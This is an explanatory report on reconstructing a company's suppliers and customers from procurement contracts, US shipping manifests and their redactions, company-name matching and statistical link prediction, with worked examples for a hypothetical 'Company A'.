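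Michael Garland, a procurement lawyer, argues that even the government cannot see its software purchases clearly. In a paper for NetChoice, a technology trade group, he wrote that prices and items often remain unclear even after someone has found the individual contracts, FedScoop reported. The paper is advocacy, arguing that the government overpays for software, but its complaint is consistent with how the records work.

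The same problem affects physical goods. The distributor that buys $44 million of sensors a year from Company A might sell half of them to federal agencies. The contract records would then show the distributor as a large government supplier, even though it makes no sensors, and Company A might not appear at all.

### A comparison with Ukraine

ProZorro, Ukraine's public procurement system, publishes more about the competition for a contract than the American data does. In an ordinary competitive tender, anyone can see the losing bidders and their prices as well as the winner, and can follow the purchase from the tender to the signed contract and its amendments. The public American data gives the number of bids but not the losers' names. The record of Palantir's State Department order, for example, shows that the agency received one bid. Losers' names can help investigators spot firms that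 take turns winning, though the losers aren't counterparties.

ProZorro also has gaps. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine allowed many purchases without competitive tenders and withheld some details of defense purchases. When a reseller wins a ProZorro tender, its name is on the contract, and an outsider still has to find out whose product the reseller sold.

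## Using shipping records, and how trading partners stay hidden in them

When a firm imports goods by sea, the shipping record often names its foreign supplier, even if neither firm publishes accounts or sells to a government. American records are especially useful because anyone can buy them. But many of them don't identify both trading partners, because importers can have names removed and the company named is often a freight company.

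### How a shipment becomes a public record

A bill of lading is a receipt for goods and a contract to transport them. It names the shipper (the sender) and the consignee (the receiver) and describes the goods. A ship's operator must give U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) a manifest, which lists the cargo on board using information from these bills.

One shipment can have two bills of lading (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, *Electronic Export Manifest for Vessel Cargo*, 2026). A freight forwarder, which arranges transport for other firms, issues a "house" bill with the details of one customer's goods. The shipping line then issues a "master" bill, which may cover many house bills. If there is no forwarder, the shipping line issues a single "simple" bill. A house or simple bill is more likely to name the firms that traded, while a master bill may name only the forwarders at each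 end.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability of Information* (2026) lets accredited reporters examine the manifests. Anyone else can buy a daily extract of the electronic data at production cost, officially on CD-ROM. Data companies obtain these records, clean up the names and resell them. S&P's Panjiva has more than a billion shipment records from 17 countries, including the United States. S&P has also owned PIERS, Panjiva's best-known competitor, since 2022. Both start from the same American customs forms, so finding a trading link in both does not confirm it.

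The extract has 22 fields. Suppose Company A imports aluminum sensor housings from a foundry in India. The main fields might look like this:

| Field | Company A's shipment | Removable on request? |
|---|---|---|
| Shipper name and address | The foundry, Pune | Yes |
| Consignee name and address | Company A, Ohio | Yes |
| Notify party name and address | Company A's customs broker | Yes |
| Description of goods | Aluminum sensor housings | No |
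| Weight and piece count | 8,400 kg, 12 pallets | No |
| Ports of loading and unloading | Nhava Sheva, Newark | No |
| Estimated arrival date | June 12 | No |
| Vessel name and voyage number | Both given | No |
| Bill of lading, container and seal numbers | All given | No |

The shipper and consignee fields show that the foundry ships to Company A. The notify party is whoever the carrier contacts when the goods arrive. It is often a broker, but it can be the real buyer when the consignee is a bank or a forwarder.

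Export records are less useful because the regulations let the public see only the American shipper's name and the destination country, not the foreign consignee. If Company A ships sensors to Germany, an outsider can learn that it has a German customer but not who that customer is.

### How complete the records are

The most thorough public assessment is *Bill of Lading Data in International Trade Research* (Flaaen, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2022), by a team based mainly at the Federal Reserve. It compared Panjiva's American import records with official statistics. From 2009 to 2021, the number of shipments and the volume of containers closely followed the Census Bureau's figures for the value of containerized sea imports. Counts at individual ports were close too. For 2019, Panjiva's records add up to 4.61 million standard containers at Los Angeles, against the port's own total of 4.71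 million, and 3.75 million at Newark, against 3.77 million. Few sea shipments seem to be missing altogether, but matching totals don't show whether the names are right.

The dates are also precise enough to track changes within a single month. India announced a national lockdown on March 24, 2020, and its export records show shipments to the United States falling almost at once. American import records show a gentler fall about four weeks later. Data for a given day are reasonably complete within two weeks, long before a company's next annual report comes out. The arrival date is usually when a shipment cleared customs, which can be later than the day the ship docked.

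The public American records cover only sea freight, which carried nearly half of imports by value in 2019 and nearly 40% of exports. The share varies greatly by country:

| Imports from | Share of value arriving by sea, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Japan | 72% |
| China | 64% |
| Germany | 52% |
| Mexico | 9% |
| Canada | 5% |

An importer that buys mainly from Mexico could therefore be almost invisible in these data. Coverage also depends on the product, since furniture usually travels by sea, while semiconductors and medical equipment are more likely to go by air. Company A's metal housings would probably appear in the records, but its chips might not. If Company A began flying the housings in to save time, the foundry would disappear from the data even though it was still supplying them.

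The American form has no field for a shipment's value. In 2021, 67.5% of Panjiva's import records had no value, and most of the rest had only an estimate, calculated by multiplying the shipment's weight by an average price. These estimates work badly for unusual goods. If a 200 kg shipment of precision sensors is worth $300,000, an average price of $100 per kilogram would value it at $20,000. Weight or container volume is a safer measure of how much a supplier ships, if the products being compared are similar. Product codes also need care, because the form has a field only for a description and Panjiva's software usually assigns the code.

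Panjiva gives shippers and consignees its own identifiers, but only 10 to 15% of the parties in the American import data also have one that links them to S&P Capital IQ. An analyst has to match the other names to companies by other means. About 4% of the raw import records share a bill of lading number with another record, and some of these may be duplicates.

Panjiva's identifiers also change as the company improves its matching, which can change results for past periods. In the first version of their paper, Flaaen, Haberkorn and colleagues (2021) found that the number of foreign shippers per American consignee was over 35% lower in April 2020 than a year before. In the 2022 version, after Panjiva had revised its identifiers, the fall over the same period was about 10%. An analyst comparing two years should therefore download both at the same time, because a saved copy of last year's data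 may use different identifiers.

The Census Bureau has much better records, which cover every mode of transport, include values, and have no redactions. But they are confidential and become available only after nearly two years, and researchers who get access cannot publish results about individual firms.

### Names that importers remove

An importer or consignee can ask CBP to keep its name and address, and those of some or all of its shippers, out of the public import data, without having to show that publication would harm it. The regulations don't let foreign shippers make this request themselves, so the foundry would have to ask Company A to make it. An American shipper can ask for its own name and address to be withheld from the public export data.

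A request covering both sides removes six of the 22 public fields: the name and address of the shipper, the consignee and the notify party. For imports, the protection lasts two years from the date CBP receives the request, and the importer is supposed to apply for renewal at least 60 days before it runs out. During that time, reporters who examine the manifests may copy a protected name but may not publish it.

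These requests are common. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Announcement of Vessel Manifest Confidentiality Online Application* (2020) put them at about 12,000 a year, which would mean roughly 24,000 are in force at any time. The agency says firms make them for an ordinary commercial reason, to keep competitors from connecting shipments to their names. A redacted name is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, as is the omission of a customer's name from an annual report.

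Flaaen and colleagues' figures for missing identifiers give an upper limit on how many names importers have removed, since identifiers can be missing for other reasons too:

| Year | Records with no shipper identifier | Records with no consignee identifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 19.9% | 16.7% |
| 2011 | 36.1% | 36.6% |
| 2014 | 25.0% | 9.8% |
| 2018 | 33.1% | 15.1% |
| 2021 | 34.1% | 19.3% |

Both shares have risen since 2014, but they have not risen steadily since 2007. The consignee share fell from 32.6% in 2012 to 10.3% in 2013, a drop so abrupt that a change in data processing seems more likely than many requests lapsing at once. The revisions also affect these figures. The 2021 version of the paper put the share of missing consignees for 2020 at 12.3%, and the 2022 version put it at 19.9%.

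A shipping record links two trading partners only if it names both. The 2021 figures imply that between 47% and 66% of import records did so, depending on how often both names were missing from the same record. About half of American imports by value arrive by sea, so the public data might identify both sides for roughly a quarter to a third of all imports by value, if shipments with and without names are worth about the same. That range overstates how many real suppliers and buyers appear, because some of the named parties are freight companies.

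Redaction is often incomplete because a request covers only the names listed in it. CBP noted in 2020 that about a tenth of requests are long, and that these usually come from large corporations with many variations of their name and address. Walmart's visible shipments are normally close to zero, but they jumped briefly in 2007 and 2012, probably because requests had expired. They jumped again in 2018, when bills began to use the name "Walmart Inc. Bentonville", and fell back in mid-2019, presumably after Walmart had asked CBP to protect that version too. Someone who didn't know this might conclude from the data that Walmart had started importing on a huge scale and then stopped.

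### Names that are missing or misleading for other reasons

A freight forwarder may appear as the shipper, the consignee or both. In Flaaen and colleagues' list of the ten largest consignees in 2020, seven are freight or shipping companies (they count eight in their text). The top two, Expeditors International and UPS Supply Chain Solutions, together received 9% of all container volume, though neither was buying the goods for itself. The researchers removed the logistics companies and similar intermediaries they could identify, which accounted for 22% of container volume.

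If the record for Company A's housings named Expeditors as the consignee, a careless analyst would map Expeditors as a customer of the foundry and of thousands of unrelated exporters. Analysts should label Expeditors as a transport provider and leave the buyer unknown until another record names it. Trading companies are harder to classify because some buy and resell goods, which makes them real counterparties.

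Some bills of lading list the consignee as "to order" or "to the order of" a bank. The holder of such a bill can transfer the right to collect the goods, so a bank can keep control of them until the buyer pays. "To order" doesn't identify a company, and a bank named this way is probably financing the sale rather than buying the goods. The notify party field is the best place to look for the buyer.

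A subsidiary may also import for the whole group. If "Company A Logistics LLC" receives the housings, the record names that subsidiary, and the sensor maker may never appear. The foundry could likewise ship through its own export company. In either case, connecting the shipment to the right firm requires ownership records.

Goods only passing through the United States also create false links. Flaaen and colleagues dealt with these by keeping only records whose consignee was in the United States or had no country listed.

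### What a redacted record still reveals

If Company A asked CBP to keep its name and those of all its shippers confidential, the June record would still show 8,400 kg of aluminum sensor housings traveling from Nhava Sheva to Newark, with the vessel, container number and date. Few firms import sensor housings, so the description alone shortens the list of possible importers. It might also include a brand or part number.

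Older records help more, because the data companies still have the names from before the request. If the foundry sent Company A about 8,400 kg of housings every six weeks until March, and unnamed shipments of the same goods continue on the same route and schedule from April, the two firms are probably still trading. The gap in named shipments has to be long enough to be informative, since about half of continuing pairs trade in only one or two months of the year.

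The timing of disappearances also helps distinguish hidden suppliers from those that lost the business. Of Company A's 40 known counterparties, 14 were missing a year later. If six of those were overseas suppliers whose names vanished in the same week, a confidentiality request would be a likelier explanation than six separate decisions to stop buying. If only the foundry vanished, it may have lost the business, although Company A can also ask CBP to hide a single supplier.

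Flaaen and colleagues warn that firms may also be more likely to redact new relationships, which can reveal trade secrets, than old ones that competitors already know about. If so, the data would make a firm's trading relationships look more stable than they are and hide many of the new partners an analyst most wants to see.

Another country's records may contain the missing name. A request to CBP doesn't affect what India publishes about its exports, and Panjiva has Indian data. An analyst could search Indian export records from several weeks before June 12 for housings bound for Newark, then compare the weight, description and, where available, the vessel and container numbers. One match on weight and description is a lead, but five in a row, each a few weeks before an unnamed American arrival, would be unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if the Indian record named only the foundry, it would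 identify the supplier.

Panjiva's 17 countries include India, the United States, Mexico, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, but not Japan, South Korea or any European country. Some countries' records also include values or cover air and land freight, so they can fill gaps not caused by redaction.

The most important loss is China, which stopped making its data available as tensions with the United States rose. Records of its exports to the United States end in March 2018, so if an American importer hides a Chinese supplier today, researchers can no longer find the name in Chinese records. The supplier may still appear in Indian or Mexican import records, but those would show only that it exports similar goods, not that it sells to the American firm.

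### What the government may soon see, and what outsiders would see

On September 2, 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) asked for comments on whether importers should have to disclose much more about their supply chains. Its notice, *Heightened Import Disclosures for Supply Chain Visibility* (2026), follows a June executive order and is aimed mainly at illegal transshipment, in which traders route goods through a third country to disguise their origin. The notice asks 64 questions and imposes no requirements yet. Comments were due on December 1, according to *CBP Seeks Comment on ANPRM Regarding New Requirements to Provide Greater Visibility* (2026), a memorandum from the law firm Bergeson. The Maritime Exchange, a shipping trade group, warned that the rule would delay cargo and raise costs, Targeted News Service reported. CBP may now use the comments to draft a proposed rule.

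One idea is to collect the documents that a foreign exporter gave its own customs authority, including export declarations and invoices. If the foundry declared $90,000 of housings to Indian customs and Company A declared $60,000 to CBP, the agency could ask why. CBP is also considering replacing the code that importers use to identify a manufacturer or shipper. The code is derived from the company's name and address, so it can change over time, and two companies can share one. Possible replacements include the Legal Entity Identifier, a standard company number. CBP also asks about technology for tracing goods and whether importers should name the party that ultimately receives them, which would help when the records show only a freight forwarder.

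Almost none of this would automatically reach outsiders. The notice concerns the rules on customs entries and record-keeping, not the public-access rules, which treat the information in an importer's customs entry as confidential. One question in the notice is whether the manufacturer code should go on the manifest, but CBP would have to add the code to the 22 public fields before outsiders could see it.

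| Information | CBP | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Names on sea imports | Yes | Yes, unless the importer has them removed |
| Names on air, truck and rail cargo filings | Yes | Generally no |
| Manufacturer or shipper code on imports | Yes | No |
| Foreign export documents for imports | Under consideration | No plan to publish |
| Foreign consignee on sea exports | Yes | No, but CBP has proposed publishing it |

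The government will also receive electronic cargo manifests for trains leaving for Canada or Mexico, under a rule that U.S. Customs and Border Protection announced in August 2026 (*Customs and Border Protection publishes Final Rule*, 2026). The rules in force before that announcement kept advance rail data from the public unless its owner agreed to release it.

A less prominent proposal, made by U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) in February 2026, would do more for outside mapping by adding the names and addresses of foreign consignees and notify parties to the public data on sea exports. Companies could still request confidentiality. CBP's *Automated Commercial Environment (ACE) Export Manifest for Vessel Cargo Test* (2026) renewed the voluntary trial of electronic export manifests in May, and the ban on copying consignee names was still in the regulations in early June. If CBP adopts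 the change, outsiders could see the names of Company A's overseas customers, at least those that receive its sensors by sea.

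## Matching names to the right organization

In filings, websites, contracts and shipping records, one company can appear under several names, and different companies can share a name. Before counting lost and new partners, an analyst has to work out which names refer to the same organization, a task known as entity resolution. The analyst can make a false split, which treats one organization as two, or a false merge, which treats two as one.

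### Why one company has many names, and one name many companies

Walmart's most common name on American import records in 2016 was WALMART STORES INC, which appeared on 1,849 bills of lading, according to Kirchner's *Name fragmentation as measurement error* (2026), a working paper from a trade-data company. By 2025 that name appeared on only one. WALMART INC appeared on none before 2018 and on 26,057 that year. Confidentiality requests probably explain some of the change in volume, but anyone who followed only one of these names would wrongly conclude that a retailer had closed or just opened. Smaller differences between names cause the same problem. In 2022, 3,343 bills named HOME DEPOT USA and none named HOME DEPOT USA INC.

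Companies also change their legal form, and old names stay in databases for years. *Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove, 2025), a study from Spain's central bank, notes that foreign characters and abbreviations also cause problems, as with "Müller AG" and "Mueller AG".

A looser search creates the opposite problem because it also returns other companies. When Kirchner searched for American consignees whose names began with TARGET, the results included both the retailer and Target Steel.

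Matching also depends on whether "the same organization" means the same legal entity or the same corporate family. Palantir and Palantir USG, for example, are separate legal entities in one family. A contract binds the entity that signed it, but a head office may choose suppliers for the whole family. It is safest to record the legal entity and its parent in separate columns, because an analyst can combine subsidiaries later but can't easily separate them once their records are combined.

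### From raw names to scored pairs

The usual procedure is to clean the names, limit the pairs to compare, score each remaining pair, set thresholds for accepting and rejecting matches, and check the uncertain pairs by hand. *Are Customs Records Consistent Across Countries* (Krizan, Tybout and colleagues, 2020) uses most of these steps to match the American importers named in Colombian export records to entries in the US Census Bureau's business register.

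They first put all names in capitals, removed punctuation, expanded CO and CORP to CORPORATION, and translated Spanish terms in American addresses, changing "Calle" to "Street", for example. Cleaning can also cause errors. If it removes legal forms, the names of two subsidiaries that differ only in "Ltd" and "GmbH" become identical, so the original names should stay in the file.

Limiting which pairs are compared, which specialists call blocking, is unavoidable in large datasets. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, Gupta (2026) studied 114,230 recipients of American federal contracts, which would make 6.5 billion pairs. Comparing only names that share a distinctive word cut this to 1.5 million. However, blocking can discard a true match before anyone has scored it. Company A doesn't need blocking, because its 14 vanished names and 18 new ones make only 252 pairs,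 and an analyst can score them all.

Krizan and colleagues then looked for exact matches on the first five words of a name, then the first four, then the first three. These rounds produced 56% of their matches. For the rest, they compared names among firms in the same ZIP code or state by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other. They gave larger firms a small bonus because larger firms tend to have more trading partners.

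### The match weight, and a worked pair

Edit counts treat all similarities alike, but some are much better evidence of a match than others. In 1969, the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out a method that accounts for this. For each field, such as the postal code, m is the probability that two records agree if they belong to the same organization, and u is the probability that they agree if they belong to different ones. When the field agrees, its match weight is log2(m/u). When it disagrees, the weight is log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. *Assessing the accuracy of individual link with varying block sizes* (2020) gives a missing value a weight of zero.

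MoJ Analytical Services, a data team at Britain's Ministry of Justice, illustrates u with records about people. Two different people have the same date of birth about 0.01% of the time and the same sex about 50% of the time. If true matches always agreed on both, a matching date of birth would add 13.3 to the score and a matching sex only 1.

Suppose one of Company A's vanished suppliers is Bexmoor Seals Ltd, and one of the new names is Orvanta Ltd. The names have nothing in common, but both firms have the same postal code and sell pressure seals. The analyst guesses that about two of the 252 pairs are true matches, so the starting odds for any pair are 2 to 250. The probabilities in this table are invented. In practice, an analyst would estimate them from hand-labeled pairs or by fitting the model to the data.

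| Evidence | m | u | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | – | – | log2(2/250) | −7.0 |
| Names differ | 0.90 | 0.001 | log2(0.10/0.999) | −3.3 |
| Same postal code | 0.80 | 0.002 | log2(0.80/0.002) | +8.6 |
| Same product | 0.90 | 0.05 | log2(0.90/0.05) | +4.2 |
| Total | | | | +2.5 |

A total of 2.5 means odds of 2^2.5, or about 5.7 to 1, so the probability that Bexmoor and Orvanta are the same company is about 85%. If the names had matched, that field would have added 9.8 instead of subtracting 3.3, and the odds would have been about 50,000 to 1.

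Fellegi and Sunter's rule uses two thresholds, as *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains. The analyst links pairs above the upper threshold, rejects pairs below the lower one, and reviews those in between by hand. For any two chosen error rates, the rule sends as few pairs as possible to review. With thresholds of, say, 99% and 10%, Bexmoor and Orvanta go to review. Real World Data Science's *Deduplicating and linking large datasets using Splink* (2023) treats even a 94% match as unsure, since most pairs score very close to 0 or 1.

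Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, given whether the two records match. This is often untrue for companies. Two sister companies on one industrial estate could easily share a postal code, a telephone number and a product. The model would count each as separate evidence of a match, so its 85% could be much too high. Outside evidence is needed to tell whether the records describe one renamed company or two sister companies.

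### Shared identifiers and their gaps

An official number is usually the best outside evidence because it normally stays the same when a company changes its name. It makes sense to look for one before comparing names.

| Identifier | Who has one | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| National company or tax number | Registered companies, within their own country | Foreign records often omit it, and some countries use several kinds |
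| Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) | Firms that take part in financial transactions | Many ordinary suppliers have none |
| Unique entity identifier (UEI) | Firms registered for American federal awards | Most firms that don't deal with the government have none |

Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove propose a central bank procedure that first checks whether a foreign company already has a code in a shared European database. If it doesn't, software uses the company's national number to look up its official name in a public register, and a language model compares that name with the reported one. A person decides the doubtful cases.

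Gupta found that 86.3% of the firms with an entry in the parent field of the UEI records listed themselves as the parent. That is correct for an independent company, but software that treated every entry as an ownership link would mostly link firms to themselves. In 248 cases, two official versions of the data both gave a separate parent, but they agreed on its identifier in only 64.9% of them. Some disagreements arose because one version did not yet reflect a takeover, and others were mistakes.

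For American listed companies, a useful check is Exhibit 21 of the annual report, which lists the company's subsidiaries but can leave out minor ones. Gupta looked up 794 subsidiaries whose names shared no distinctive word with their parent's and found 64.2% of them in the parent's exhibit, compared with 0.16% in the exhibits of randomly chosen other parents.

### How often matching goes wrong

Krizan and colleagues were able to count false splits, which is rarely possible, because each country's customs records reliably identify its own firms. American import records identify a foreign supplier only by its manufacturer code. Counting these codes gives 13,500 Colombian firms that exported manufactured goods to the United States from 2007 to 2013, whereas Colombian records, which use tax numbers, show 7,281. Colombian records similarly overcount American importers. The names and addresses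 in them give 18,194 importers, even after cleaning, compared with 9,400 in American records.

Most of the excess in Colombian exporters seems to come from the manufacturer codes. When the researchers built codes from the names and addresses in Colombia's own records, they again got about twice as many codes as firms. Some of the extra exporters may also be firms from elsewhere that importers mislabeled as Colombian.

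The code's construction explains why. Kamal and Monarch (2017) write in the Federal Reserve paper *Identifying Foreign Suppliers in U.S. Import Data* that the code combines two letters for the country, three from each of the first two words of the name, up to four digits from the street address, and three letters of the city. If Company A's foundry is Deccan Light Castings of 1420 Station Road, Pune, its code is INDECLIG1420PUN. A customs broker who leaves out the street number creates a second code for the same foundry. An unrelated Deccan Lighting at 1420 Market Road in Pune would have the same code as the foundry.

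Kamal and Monarch applied the recipe to about 75,000 Chinese exporters to test how often that kind of clash could happen. Only 63.4% got a code that no other exporter shared. Within a narrowly defined industry, an average of 95.7% did, so adding the product to the name and address prevents most false merges.

Grouping nearly identical codes in the 2011 American data cut the number of foreign suppliers by 29%, from 1,287,630 to 911,765. Of the merged codes, 30.4% shared a buyer with the code they joined, compared with 0.6% of randomly paired codes from the same country. This suggests many of the merges were right, but it can't show how many were wrong. Heise and Dam (2023), in *Generating a Time-Consistent Manufacturer ID (MID) in Census Import Data*, later used economic information to narrow the candidates, and their supplier counts match outside figures relatively well.

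The two customs studies differ on how much these errors matter for turnover. Krizan and colleagues conclude that the codes make trading relationships look shorter-lived than they are. Kamal and Monarch found that grouping similar codes hardly changed the share of suppliers that disappeared from one year to the next. Both could be right, because grouping codes by spelling repairs typing errors but would not link a company's old and new codes after a complete change of name.

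Outsiders can make the same mistakes, because they work with the same kinds of names and addresses. After pairing buyers with sellers, Krizan and colleagues could match only about 27% of individual American import transactions to a Colombian export, using the product category, month and value but no vessel or container numbers. Failing to find a matching shipment is therefore weak evidence that it never existed.

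### What language models add

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of language models on this task. The test uses records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources, and professional analysts decided which records matched. On F1, the standard score, which combines precision and recall, a conventional matcher scored 91.3% and the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 99.0%.

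F1 makes the conventional matcher look better than it was, because 77% of the pairs were true matches and answering "same" every time would have scored 87.0%. The conventional matcher wrongly joined about 62% of the non-matching pairs, while GPT-4o joined about 4%, a far larger difference than in their F1 scores. OpenSanctions, which runs the database, had deliberately set its matcher to accept doubtful pairs so that its analysts would miss as little as possible.

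The result may not fully apply to companies. Only 23% of the pairs involve companies or other organizations, and Smith and colleagues give no separate score for them. Another third are matches that the database created automatically, which raises every method's score. The language models' remaining mistakes mostly involved names written in different scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic, and records with small data-entry errors.

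The Spanish study is about companies, but it tests only 65 Portuguese cases. Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove report that spelling comparisons wrongly accepted 20–40% of the non-matches and chat-style language models 40–80%, although their abstract calls the second range "lower". One model accepted every case and still had an F1 of 95.9%, which implies that the set contained only about five non-matches. Error rates of 20% to 80% therefore represent one to four mistakes, too few to rank the methods.

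Both tests gave the models pairs to judge, but the harder problem is often finding the right pair. Gupta measured this for subsidiaries and parents. The best conventional spelling method recognized 100% of the pairs with identical names, 49.9% of those that shared a distinctive word, and 4.2% of those that shared none, such as Blue Aerospace and its owner HEICO. Seven methods for choosing which pairs to compare, even when combined, left out 93.2% of the last group. A better model can't recognize those missing pairs unless another source, such as an ownership filing, is used to select them for comparison.

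A language model could make such suggestions itself, since it may have learned in training that one company bought or renamed another. Gupta did not test this. An analyst who tries it should confirm each answer in a register.

### What each error does to the map

A false split creates one exit and one entry that never happened. When Bexmoor becomes Orvanta, Company A seems to lose one supplier and gain another. A split within a single year can hide how much a firm depends on a customer, because a customer that accounts for 12% of sales could look like two with 6% each.

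Splitting the firm under study across several names is worse than splitting one of its partners, because it can affect every partner at once. In 2016, 145 shippers sent goods to MATTEL INC. None of them did in 2024, but Kirchner found 22 still shipping to Mattel under its other names. The search for Company A's partners should therefore begin with a list of every name Company A has used.

Merging separate organizations by mistake can create a false hub in the network. In the federal data that Gupta examined, a moving company appears as the parent of 103 waste-management entities. Anyone who grouped firms by parent would attribute all of those entities' contracts to the moving company.

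Treating two companies with the same name as one can create a false loop. Suppose Company A sells sensors to Delta Trading in Ohio, and an unrelated Delta Trading in Dubai sells metal to a broker that supplies Company A. If the analyst merges the two Deltas, goods seem to travel from Company A to Delta, on to the broker and back to Company A. The map then contains the pattern that an investigator of circular deals would look for, even though no goods moved in a circle.

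False merges can also hide changes. If Company A stops buying from a company called Delta in Ohio and starts buying from a different Delta in Dubai, a merged record shows an uninterrupted relationship.

### Company A's corrected counts

The analyst settles the Bexmoor case by hand. The national register lists Bexmoor Seals Ltd and Orvanta Ltd under the same company number and records a change of name in March. The analyst finds another rename in the federal contract data, where Lakemont Instruments Inc and Veridane Inc have the same UEI. Veridane is the current name of an existing customer.

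| | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Partners in the first year | 40 | 40 |
| Still present a year later | 26 | 28 |
| Exits | 14 | 12 |
| Entries | 18 | 16 |
| Partners in the second year | 44 | 44 |

Matching the two renamed organizations to their old names removes two exits and two entries but leaves each year's total unchanged. The 16 entries still include the five young trading companies and the two businesses run by AI agents. Whether 12 exits is unusual depends on normal turnover. A register entry can't rule out that someone set up a company as a front.

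The 26 names that appear in both years need checking too, because the same name could belong to a different company in the second year. Comparing company numbers or addresses would reveal this in most cases.

### A minimum audit

Company A's map is small enough to check completely. For a larger map, the analyst should check a random sample of the accepted matches by hand, without looking at their scores. If 188 of 200 are correct, precision is 94%, with a margin of error of roughly three or four percentage points.

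Recall takes more work to estimate because missed matches are not in the list of accepted pairs. One way is to pick 100 names at random and search registers and ownership filings for every other name each company uses. If the search finds 120 other names and the matching procedure had found 90 of them, recall is 75%, or somewhat less if the search also missed a few.

Both figures should be broken down by how similar the names are. The spelling method that identified 4.2% of Gupta's hardest pairs had an overall F1 of 76.8%, largely because more than half of the true pairs had identical names. An overall score like that gives almost no information about how well the method matches names after renames and acquisitions, the cases most likely to produce false exits.

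The analyst should then rerun the analysis with stricter and looser matching. For example, another of Company A's vanished names might resemble a new one, but the pair scores only 60% and neither name has an official number.

| Matching rule | Exits | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: identical names only | 14 | 18 |
| Main: identical names or a shared official number | 12 | 16 |
| Loose: also accept pairs above 50% | 11 | 15 |

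The main count stays at 12 exits and 16 entries because nothing has confirmed the extra pair. If a later conclusion about Company A holds at 14 exits but not at 11, it depends on how the analyst matched the names, and the analyst should say so when reporting the findings.

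## Estimating links that no record shows

After name matching, Company A has 44 known partners, but the records probably miss dozens more. Statistics can help in two ways. Link prediction estimates the chance that one firm supplies another. Network inference estimates the shape of a whole network, such as how many customers firms have and which industries trade with each other. Mungo and colleagues treat these as separate tasks in their review. The difference matters here because an estimated network can have the right shape even if most of its individual links are wrong.

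### Predicting whether two firms trade

A link prediction model starts with pairs of firms, some that trade according to the records and others that apparently don't. The analyst describes each pair by features that could make trade more likely, such as the firms' products, their sizes, the distance between them and their existing partners. The model learns which features go with real links and then scores new pairs.

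In *Predicting Hidden Links in Supply Networks* (2018), Brintrup, Wichmann and colleagues tried to predict missing links among the suppliers of Jaguar Land Rover, Saab and Volvo, using an industry database built from surveys of car-parts firms. Their most useful product feature was how often other makers of the seller's products supply other makers of the buyer's products. Fabric makers often supply makers of door trim, so a pair of that kind gets a higher score. They also used shared customers. Firms that buy from Magna International tend to buy from Mahle, so a known Magna customer is more likely to buy from Mahle. The other features were how many partners each firm already has and how far the two firms' products overlap, which may mark them as competitors.

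The researchers trained two simple models on 70% of the data, using as many unlinked pairs as real links, and tested them on the rest. Both had an AUROC of about 0.8.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen unlinked pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model scores two real links at 0.9 and 0.4, and three unlinked pairs at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The real link scores higher in five of the six possible comparisons between a real link and an unlinked pair, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

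Kosasih and Brintrup later reached about 0.95 on carmaking data with a graph neural network in *A machine learning approach for predicting hidden links in supply chain*. This kind of model takes the two firms and their neighbors in the known network, combines information along the links between them, and estimates the probability that the two firms are linked. Because it doesn't rely on features that a researcher designed, it can pick up patterns nobody thought to measure, but its predictions are harder to explain. A similar approach in *Graph Neural Poisson Models for Supply Chain Relationship Forecasting* (2025) had an AUROC of 0.94 when forecasting new links among 87,969 firms.

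### Why most predicted links are false

Even when a model has an AUROC of 0.95, usually fewer than 95% of the links it reports are real, because real links are so rare.

An economy of 10,000 firms has about 100 million ordered pairs, since each firm could supply 9,999 others. In this example, 100,000 of those pairs are real links, and a test detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the unlinked pairs. Such a test would normally have an AUROC of about 0.93 or more. The table compares its results on the whole economy with its results on a balanced sample, which has as many unlinked pairs as links.

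| | Whole economy | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Real links | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Unlinked pairs | 99,890,000 | 100,000 |
| Real links that the test finds | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| False alarms | 4,994,500 | 5,000 |
| Share of reported links that are real (precision) | 1.8% | 94.7% |

The test and its AUROC are the same in both columns, but in the whole economy more than 98% of the links it identifies are false. For half of the identified links to be real while the test still finds 90% of all real links, it could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 unlinked pairs.

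Many published scores come from balanced samples. For example, Mungo and colleagues describe a Japanese study that tested about 34,000 links against an equal number of unlinked pairs and reported an F1 score of 0.85. The test in the table would have an F1 score of 0.92 on the balanced sample and 0.03 on the whole economy. An F1 score therefore means little unless the study also gives the ratio of links to unlinked pairs.

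Brintrup and colleagues reported results at realistic ratios of linked to unlinked pairs. On the Jaguar Land Rover network, one of their models correctly predicted 501 of 749 links but also flagged 45,878 pairs with no recorded link, so only 1.1% of the links it predicted were recorded. This was almost five times better than picking pairs at random. Some of the apparent mistakes may be real links that the database lacks. But even if the database lacked as many links as it contained, and the model found those equally well, precision would rise only to about 2%.

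The highest-scoring predictions are much more useful. On the Volvo network, Brintrup and colleagues could choose a cutoff at which half of the predictions were right, though this recovered only 19% of the links. That cutoff leaves about 600 predictions from roughly a million pairs, few enough for a person to check.

Narrowing the set of candidate firms also helps. Suppose 200 firms make pressure seals and five of them supply Company A. The test in the table would find four or five of the real suppliers and wrongly flag about ten other firms, so roughly a third of its predictions would be right. It would probably do worse in practice, because much of a model's success comes from ruling out absurd pairs, such as a bakery supplying a shipyard, and product type can't separate one seal maker from another.

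### Using a model in another country

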